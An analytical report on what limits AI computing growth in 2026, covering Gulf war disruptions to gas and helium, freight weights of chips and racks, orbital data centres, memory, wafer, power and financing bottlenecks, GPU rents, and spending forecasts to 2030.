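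Qatar's gas exports recovered slowly. In June a person familiar with QatarEnergy, the state gas company, said it could restart all its undamaged units within a month, according to gCaptain's *QatarEnergy Ready to Restart LNG Output, Reach Current Capacity in One Month* (2026). In November Qatar was shipping about 1.4 cargoes a day, still around half the pre-war rate. Gas in Europe and Asia cost roughly twice what it had before the war, according to Abdulhameed's *Qatar’s LNG exports hit highest level since start of Middle East war* (2026). That was a larger increase than the 70% Epoch AI used in April.

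Helium stayed scarce too. Spot prices rose by 40–100% almost at once and had tripled by October, according to CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues* (2026). Buyers with long-term contracts faced smaller price increases. For example, *Nippon Sanso raises helium prices over 30%* (Chiang, 2026) reports that the Japanese supplier raised its prices by just over 30% from July. Russia restricted helium exports in April and China temporarily banned them in July, which probably made the shortage worse than the loss of Qatar's supply alone would have. The American government added helium to its list of critical materials in October.

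Chipmakers coped by changing suppliers. By July the United States had become the main source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). The switch took about four months, which fits the estimate that factories need months to approve a new source.

TSMC's results show no sign of a lost quarter. Its revenue in July to September was 50.9% higher than a year earlier. October's revenue rose 59.7% to a record NT$586.9 billion, according to 黃 (2026), in *台積電10月營收衝上5,868億元！再創單月歷史新高、年增近6成*. Growth for the first ten months was 43.3%, so growth sped up after the closure. The operating margin in the third quarter was 58.7%, which makes a serious energy or helium problem unlikely. Higher prices can also raise revenue, but 黃 reports that TSMC's factories were still running at high utilisation.

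Some smaller chipmakers had more trouble. One of the three helium suppliers to Polar Semiconductor, a Minnesota manufacturer, restricted its allocations, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). A chemist interviewed for the article had not heard of any company shutting a plant. The Asia Group had expected the pressure to fall on small factories in Malaysia and Vietnam, which have thin profit margins and low reserves.

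Papic was therefore wrong about chip production, and the June deadline also passed without a visible fall in output. Both forecasts correctly identified a dependence on the Gulf but wrongly implied that every buyer would lose the same share of supply. Epoch AI argued that the most profitable buyers would get what was left, and this proved right for helium and power.

That argument works only when other suppliers exist. The Hormuz closure blocked inputs that the United States and other countries also sell, and the factories were undamaged. A blockade of Taiwan would stop TSMC's finished wafers, and buyers could find few substitutes elsewhere, so the Hormuz closure is weak evidence about how AI would fare in that case.

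The war did raise other costs. The Asia Group reports that aluminium prices rose 20–30% in a year, partly because of lost Gulf supply, and that copper became more expensive because refiners use acid made from sulphur that passes through the strait. Iran also attacked Amazon and Oracle data centres in the Gulf and threatened Stargate UAE, a planned site of at least one gigawatt. Epoch AI expected the Gulf to host no more than about a tenth of the world's AI data centres, so cancelling projects there would mostly move construction elsewhere rather than reduce it.

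### How much a gigawatt weighs

The Financial Times also warned that Cathay Pacific's cargo division, which carries about 30% of the world's wafer freight, had limited access to its Dubai hub because of the war.

However, a 12-inch wafer weighs only about 128 grams. Dylan Patel estimates that one gigawatt of Rubin chips requires 231,000 wafers, which would weigh about 30 tonnes without their protective boxes. A Boeing 777 freighter carries about 100 tonnes.

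Finished racks are far heavier. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 weighs about 1.36 tonnes. Assuming a rated power of 1.2 kilowatts per GPU and Epoch AI's overhead factors, each rack needs about 151 kilowatts of IT power, so one gigawatt of IT power is enough for about 6,600 racks.

| Racks for one gigawatt of IT power | Number | Tonnes per rack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 6,600 | 1.36 | 9,000 tonnes |
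| Rubin, if its racks weigh the same | 3,557 | 1.36 | 4,800 tonnes |
| Rubin, if its racks weigh two tonnes | 3,557 | 2 | 7,100 tonnes |

Network equipment and packaging bring the Blackwell figure for one gigawatt to roughly 10,000 tonnes, or a hundred flights by large freighters. That is less than half a per cent of the cargo that passes through Taoyuan airport each year. Taoyuan handles most of Taiwan's air cargo and moves a little over two million tonnes a year, including imports and goods in transit.

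The AI chips added in 2026 need about 19 GW of IT power. If all of them flew out of Taiwan in finished racks, the racks would weigh about 190,000 tonnes, or 8–9% of Taoyuan airport's cargo traffic. The true share must be lower, because manufacturers assemble many racks in Mexico and the United States and some of the chips are not Nvidia's. A manufacturer can fly just the circuit boards and add the heavy frames, power supplies and cooling parts near the data centre.

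If new chips need 199 GW in 2030, as projected earlier, even the lighter Rubin racks would weigh 1.0–1.4 million tonnes, about half the cargo Taoyuan airport handles now. Airlines carry more than 60 million tonnes of cargo a year worldwide, so this would be about 2% of the total. Taoyuan might need new cargo terminals, but airlines would have enough aircraft.

Freight costs hardly matter to the buyer. At $10 a kilogram, a high price for a flight across the Pacific, flying 10,000 tonnes of racks would cost $100 million, about 0.2% of Liu's $47 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre. Sending them by sea would be cheaper but take several weeks. The site's servers and networks lose about $100 million of value for each week they are idle, so a four-week voyage would waste about $400 million.

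If no cargo planes were available, AI companies could still move chips by ship. Each delivery would arrive about a month later, but the number of chips arriving each month would soon recover, because the longer journey wouldn't reduce the number sent. The world's stock of AI chips is growing 2.6-fold a year, so this one-time delay would leave the installed stock about 8% smaller on any given date than it would otherwise have been.

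### Transformers and turbines

Heavy power equipment travels by ship because few aircraft could lift even the lightest pieces. A large transformer can weigh 100–400 tonnes and a big gas turbine several hundred, and manufacturers can't split them into small loads. From the port, they go by special railway wagon or a trailer with dozens of axles, on a route where engineers have checked the bridges.

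Even so, six weeks at sea adds only 3–4% to the three or four years buyers wait for the factory to deliver. Closing a strait could add a few more weeks by forcing ships to take a longer route. It would do more damage by raising the price of steel, copper and fuel or by disrupting the factories. South Korea, one of the countries hit hardest by the Hormuz closure, is a major supplier of transformers to the United States.

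### Data centres in orbit

Weight matters much more for cargo that goes into space. Several companies have proposed putting AI chips on satellites, where sunlight is almost continuous and developers don't need a grid connection or a town's permission. Starcloud, an American start-up, put an H100 into orbit in November 2025 and has proposed a 5 GW data centre with panels about four kilometres across. That month Google described Project Suncatcher, a plan for clusters of satellites carrying its TPU chips, with two prototypes due by early 2027. Elon Musk's plan for 100 GW a year is by far the largest.

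A rough estimate of the mass starts with the panels. Sunlight in orbit delivers 1,361 watts per square metre. Panels that convert a quarter of it produce about 340 watts per square metre, so one gigawatt needs about three square kilometres of panels.

The chips then turn that power into heat. A satellite can lose that heat only by radiating it, because there is no air or water to carry it away. A surface at 60°C radiates about 630 watts per square metre from each side, or 1,260 from both. Radiating one gigawatt therefore takes at least 0.8 square kilometres of radiator, and somewhat more in practice because the radiator also absorbs heat from the Earth.

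| Part | Lighter design | Heavier design |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels, 3 km² | 3,000 tonnes (1 kg per m²) | 9,000 tonnes (3 kg per m²) |
| Radiators, 0.8 km² | 2,400 tonnes (3 kg per m²) | 6,400 tonnes (8 kg per m²) |
| Servers | 2,000 tonnes (stripped down) | 5,000 tonnes (as on the ground) |
| Total | 7,400 tonnes | 20,400 tonnes |

The weights per square metre are assumptions. The heavier column is close to what good existing hardware achieves, and the lighter one requires better panels and radiators than satellites carry today. Neither includes engines, fuel or the supporting frame. In February 2026 Musk gave a figure of 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne, or 10,000 tonnes per gigawatt, which is near the optimistic end.

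By coincidence, a gigawatt of Blackwell racks on the ground weighs about the same. A hundred cargo flights are routine for one airport, but lifting 10,000 tonnes into orbit would be unprecedented. SpaceX's Falcon 9, the rocket that flies most often, made about 165 flights in 2025 and carried at most 2,800 tonnes, at up to 17 tonnes per flight. SpaceX is designing its much larger Starship to carry 100 tonnes or more, so one gigawatt would take about 75–200 Starship flights. Musk's 100 GW a year would weigh a million tonnes and take 10,000 flights, or 27 a day.

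The cost depends mainly on the launch price. At about $1,500 per kilogram, near the lowest list price for existing rockets, launching 10,000 tonnes would cost $15 billion. An orbital site would save the $12 billion that Epoch AI estimates for constructing a one-gigawatt data centre on the ground, plus about $3 billion of electricity over five years. The launch would use up that saving, leaving nothing for panels and radiators. Google's researchers estimated that launch prices might fall to $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s. At that price, the launch would cost $2 billion and leave $13 billion for building the satellites.

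Chips would also have to work without repairs, because technicians can't replace a failed GPU in orbit, and it is hard to refit a satellite when its chips are out of date. Google's researchers exposed TPUs to a proton beam and concluded that they could survive the radiation of a five-year mission. It is also hard to exchange data between satellites as fast as between racks in one building. Google hopes to solve this by flying the satellites only a few hundred metres apart.

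In his March 2026 interview, Patel argued that GPUs in space would not matter this decade. He expects chips to be the scarcest input, so spending months testing, packing and launching them would be a serious waste. Orbit would help most if permits and electricity on the ground became much harder to get. It would not increase the supply of chips, because a gigawatt in space needs about as many wafers and EUV exposures as a gigawatt in Texas.

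## Power, chips or money: which limit binds in late 2026

In late 2026 buyers were waiting for memory, wafers, turbines, transformers and rented GPUs, so a shortage alone does not identify the binding limit. Three signs help identify it: its price rises far above the cost of making it, the queue for it lengthens, and other inputs sit idle until it arrives.

Idle inputs are the strongest sign of which limit binds, because they show that more of some other input would put more computing power to work. But companies rarely publish what they have in storage, and chips normally take a quarter or two to install, so some are idle even when nothing else is short. Queues can include speculative orders, such as the phantom requests for grid connections in Texas. Prices can also mislead, because some suppliers, such as ASML, ration their output instead of charging more.

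Growth rates alone can't show which limit binds, because a slow-growing input holds AI back only if AI can't take a larger share of it. A Stanford course page calls energy the current bottleneck because, by its figures, energy capacity is growing 15% a year and chip production 45%. But data centres used only 4.7% of American electricity in 2024, and they can also generate their own.

### Memory, wafers and substrates

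Memory has the clearest price signal. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, the research firm Counterpoint estimates that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments rose only about 4%. If both figures compare the same two quarters, the average price rose to about 4.5 times its earlier level. The contract price of one common type of chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

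Memory makers' gross margins have reportedly reached 88–90%, according to 李's *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析*, an account of a 23 October panel with Dylan Patel and Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon. At those margins, memory sells for eight to ten times its production cost. Nvidia's 75% margin implies a price four times its cost.

According to TrendForce, cited in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), memory prices are rising more slowly because long-term agreements cap the price of nearly half the memory that customers buy, and because phone and PC makers can hardly absorb further increases. The slowdown therefore does not necessarily mean that the shortage is easing. TrendForce expects fourth-quarter contract prices to rise by 10–15% for ordinary DRAM and by 15–20% when HBM is included, so it must expect HBM prices to rise faster.

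Memory makers give up revenue when they make HBM instead of ordinary DRAM. Counterpoint puts the average DRAM price at about $2 per gigabit and expects HBM4 to approach $4, but HBM uses three to four times as much wafer per gigabit. A wafer therefore brings in $6–8 as ordinary DRAM for every $4 it would bring in as HBM4, so AI companies can get more HBM only by paying more or signing contracts early.

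AI also needs ordinary DRAM. Revenue from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) nearly doubled in the third quarter, but HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell because AI agents do much of their work on ordinary processors with ordinary memory. The shortage is therefore of DRAM in general, and moving wafers between the two kinds would not end it.

TSMC's wafer prices are a weaker signal of scarcity. Its 3-nanometre capacity is scarce, but its operating margin of 58.7% implies prices about 2.4 times its costs. Patel told the October panel that substrates, the layered boards that connect a packaged chip to a circuit board, were among the most critical limits because Japanese suppliers were expanding cautiously. This is one analyst's account, so it is weaker evidence than memory prices, but a chip can't ship without its substrate.

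Suppliers can't expand quickly before 2028. Rasgon thought spending on chip-making equipment might reach $155 billion in 2026, up from the $120 billion expected in January, because manufacturers were fitting more machines into existing factories. New cleanrooms start to open in 2027, but most of the extra space opens in 2028 and 2029.

### What GPU rents show

GPU rental prices rose through the autumn for every type except the oldest. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) gives prices for early September, and *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives them for late November.

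| GPU | 7 September, per hour | 28 November, per hour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.28 | $2.95 | −10% |
| H200 | $4.56 | $6.88 | +51% |
| B200 (Blackwell) | $6.75 | $9.52 | +41% |
| B300 (Blackwell) | – | $10.85 | – |

The two sources may use different methods. In mid-October, one index of transactions put H100 rental at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A difference of that size could explain the fall for the H100 but probably not the rises for the H200 and B200.

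These rents are far above cost. Epoch puts the cost of a one-gigawatt site at $8.5 billion a year, which comes to about $2 per GPU-hour across about 475,000 Blackwell GPUs. Even if half the GPUs went unrented, $9.52 would be more than twice the cost per rented hour. Most customers pay less under long contracts, but the price of the last available GPU indicates scarcity.

Memory appears to be scarce, judging by rental prices for the H200. It has the same processor as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory instead of 80. Renting an H200 cost 39% more than renting an H100 in September and 133% more in November. The growth of AI agents that must hold long documents and histories could explain why customers paid so much for the extra memory.

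GPUs were also in short supply. In April, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that customers had already booked all the rental capacity due to open until August or September. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described usage limits and outages for Anthropic's paying customers. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to generate them.

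### Power, buildings and workers

High rents could equally come from a shortage of buildings with power, so the test has to look at those buildings separately. SemiAnalysis noted in March 2026 that capacity prices in PJM, the payments that keep power plants available for the busiest hours, had risen 9.3-fold in a single auction, from about $29 to $270 per megawatt per day. But at the higher price, a one-gigawatt site that peaks at 1.2 GW would pay about $118 million a year for capacity, or 1.4% of its yearly cost.

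The waiting list for turbines extends past 2030, and one buyer paid 16% above the factory price to skip it. That premium is far smaller than the memory makers' margins, partly because developers can buy engines or fuel cells instead of turbines.

In autumn 2025 Nadella said Microsoft had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power. By March 2026 Chiam and colleagues wrote that the cloud companies would spend more if they could get the chips, and Chiam later said there were too few chips to fill the data centres under construction. This points to chips as the limit, but nearly all of the direct evidence of buildings waiting for chips comes from SemiAnalysis.

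Chip designers are accepting shorter HBM stacks so that they can make more chips, which would be pointless if they expected the chips to sit in storage. This is indirect evidence that chip supply is a tighter limit than power. Some companies still have chips they can't power, as Nadella described, because they can't easily trade with developers that have grid connections but lack chips.

Skilled labour is scarce, but there is little sign yet that it limits how fast data centres are built. In *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck*, Killian (2026) warned in June that a lack of skilled workers could slow data centres despite billions in funding. SemiAnalysis estimates a shortage of 288,000 workers, but that figure is for 2027. Oracle's campus at Abilene grew from two working buildings to an estimated eight in little more than six months.

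Data centre construction could become the limit again in 2027. The AI chips added in 2026 need about 27 GW including cooling. If that figure grows by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8, the chips sold in 2027 will need 41–49 GW. Patel expects nearly 50 GW of data centres to be under construction worldwide in 2027, including about 35 GW in the United States. If a site takes 12 to 18 months to build, 33–50 GW would open in a year, which leaves little or no margin for delays.

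### Money

Footprint arguments usually leave out money. Forecasts of AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). FactSet (2026) expected Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to spend a combined total of more than $690 billion in their 2026 financial years. Vanguard puts the big cloud companies' total at $777 billion, up from $416 billion in 2025.

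This spending is growing by about 70% a year, while the five companies' operating cash flow is growing by about 23%, according to an Epoch AI analysis reported in The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Amazon had $1.2 billion left after capital spending in the year to March 2026, down from about $26 billion a year earlier. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares.

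Interest rates depend heavily on the borrower. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for data centres and chips that Anthropic will use. Anthropic announced the programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than one gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. They accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part because the chip company Broadcom promised to cover much of any loss, but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without that promise.

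Other borrowers pay much more. By October the American government was paying over 5% on ten-year debt, and CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded nearly 15%, according to 李. A developer that borrowed the full $38 billion for a one-gigawatt site, repaying the servers over five years and the building over 15, would pay about $2.5 billion a year more at 15% than at 5.75%. That is twice as much as it would lose if its electricity price tripled.

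A B200 rented all year at November's price would bring in $83,000, roughly what Bernstein says a Blackwell GPU costs with its share of the rack. Lenders are asking for 15% interest, which suggests they don't expect such rents to last.

Money is already the binding limit for some companies. Patel said that firms other than the giant cloud companies account for nearly half of construction demand and struggle to borrow unless one of those giants promises to buy the computing. Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the binding constraint in the near term, but its analysis relies on Anthropic, a fast-growing customer backed by Google and Broadcom, and provides little evidence about weaker borrowers. In a downturn, suppliers that guarantee their customers' debts would lose money on both lower sales and the guarantees.

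Investors grew more doubtful in the autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) attributes the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money as Alphabet did, but companies place orders many months ahead, so any cut in construction would show up mainly in 2027.

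### Whether demand will last

All of these limits would disappear if customers wanted less computing. Burry argued in May that Nvidia sells to a few large buyers whose demand comes from a phase of training and benchmarking "that will not last". He describes a bullwhip effect, in which each company in a supply chain orders extra to be safe, so a modest rise in final demand becomes a huge rise in factory orders. When final demand slows, the orders collapse. *The AI Bullwhip* (Tunguz, 2026) uses the same idea to explain why shortages have moved from GPUs in 2023 to memory, processors, disk drives and data centre buildings.

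OpenAI's recent results fit Burry's view. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged from two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, but it reportedly had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion.

Burry argues that Nvidia's sales exaggerate final demand, so Nvidia's growth is a weak reply to him, although its quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, as Xinhua reported on 17 November. Anthropic's growth is better evidence, because its money comes from people and companies that use AI. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at over $47 billion in May 2026, about five times the figure five months earlier. Patel said that Anthropic took in more cash than it spent in the second quarter, with a gross margin above 70%, according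 to 张 in *SemiAnalysis最新访谈*. Epoch AI's data show that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter and that this spending is growing fourfold a year.

Some of Anthropic's customers may also be experimenting and would cut back after a trial period. Patel's 90-person firm raised its annual AI spending from less than $100,000 in November 2025 to about $11 million by mid-2026, and few companies can keep increasing their spending at that rate.

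Chip rents so far give little support to Burry's 2025 argument that technology companies inflated their profits by assuming that chips would last too long. In September, customers were paying 22% more to rent a four-year-old type of chip than a month earlier. Falling rents should be the first sign of a collapse in demand, but rents for Blackwells and H200s were still high in late November.

### Who names which limit

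People in the industry disagree about which limit binds partly because they see different parts of the industry. *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* (Liu, 2026) reports that research firms at SEMICON West, an October trade show for chip-making equipment, named power and the grid, construction speed, immature technology and funding as obstacles beyond chips. The Information describes a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out GPUs, under a heading that names capital, not compute, as the main bottleneck. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) calls high-bandwidth memory (HBM) "perhaps the most binding constraint" as of late 2025.

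| Who | Date | Limit named | Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadella, Microsoft | Autumn 2025 | Buildings with power | Buys chips and rents out computing |
| Chiam and colleagues | March 2026 | 3-nanometre wafers and memory | Sell forecasts of chips and data centres |
| Patel, SemiAnalysis | October 2026 | Substrates and memory, ahead of power | Same firm |
| SK Hynix | October 2026 | Memory, until 2030 | Sells memory |
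| Firms at SEMICON West | October 2026 | Power, construction, technology and funding, as well as chips | Sell market research |
| GPU rental companies | 2026 | Money | Borrow to buy GPUs |
| Epoch AI | November 2026 | HBM, as of late 2025 | Publishes free data and sells custom research |

SK Hynix and the rental companies gain most directly if people believe their answers. Customers who fear a long memory shortage sign larger contracts, and lenders who think that only money is missing are more likely to lend. Nadella had less to gain, since admitting that Microsoft couldn't use its chips made the company look badly prepared. SemiAnalysis sells research on both chips and power, so it has no obvious reason to favour either. Whatever SK Hynix's motives, the prices support its answer, at least for 2026.

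### Why growth slowed after 2023

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Most of that slowdown was a return to normal after a surge, when companies rushed to buy H100s following the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI then used a small enough share of suppliers' output that they could multiply that share. If sixfold growth had continued for three more years, the chips sold in 2026 alone would need about 260 GW of IT power, more than half the average output of all American power plants.

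Limited supply probably explains why growth settled at about 2.5-fold. HBM sales and TSMC's packaging capacity grew only 2.2- to 2.4-fold a year up to the end of 2025, and both the memory and the packaging were close to sold out for much of that time. The total computing power of chips sold could not have grown much faster without more memory and packaging, or a large jump in the computing power of each chip.

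Epoch AI finds it statistically uncertain whether growth has slowed further. If it has, the best explanation is a lull between chip generations, since sales jump when a new one arrives. The total computing power of the Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, while the number of chips rose by about 65%. If growth stays below 2.5-fold after Nvidia has sold Rubin chips for several quarters, a physical limit or weaker demand will be the more likely cause.

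### Up to 2030 and beyond

Memory is the most likely binding limit until the end of 2027, followed closely by wafers and substrates. Some companies are instead limited by a shortage of finished buildings with power, which could become the limit for the whole industry if chip makers deliver on time but builders don't.

From 2028 to 2030 the question is how much investors will spend. On the growth trend described earlier, new chips would need 199 GW of IT power in 2030. At $38–60 billion per gigawatt (Patel puts current costs above $60 billion), that would cost $7.6–12 trillion in one year, or 6–10% of today's world output. Epoch AI notes that AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year and that faster growth in chip production would require dramatic economic changes. Continuing at the present rate would also require large economic changes.

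Forecasters expect far less spending. Vanguard's forecast for the giant cloud companies rises to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. If all other builders together spent as much, the total for 2026–2030 would be about $10.8 trillion. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026) also discusses spending of more than $10 trillion by the end of the decade, and whether so much borrowing could raise interest rates enough to cause a sovereign debt crisis. Ten trillion dollars would buy 170–260 GW over the five years, about 40–60% of the 425 GW that the trend requires.

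Spending of $2.4 trillion in 2030 would pay for 40–63 GW of new chips. Making them would take 140–220 of the 730–780 EUV lithography machines then in use, roughly the same share as in 2026, so lithography would not be the limit. EUV machines would become the limit before 2030 only if spending ran well above these forecasts. That could easily happen, since analysts in January underestimated 2026 spending by more than a third. The outcome depends mostly on whether AI revenue keeps growing as Anthropic's did in early 2026 or levels off as OpenAI's did in the autumn.

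Forecasts for the 2030s are much less reliable. According to 龙, in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*, Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to have more than 100 GW between them by 2030, and the world to approach a terawatt (1,000 GW) by 2040. By then, he thinks, energy on the ground will be the main limit and over half of new computing capacity will go into orbit, compared with less than 1% in 2030. One terawatt running all year would use 8,760 TWh, more than a quarter of the electricity the IEA expects the world to use in 2030. AI could no longer get that much by taking slightly more of other users' share, so generating capacity would have to grow about as fast as AI does.
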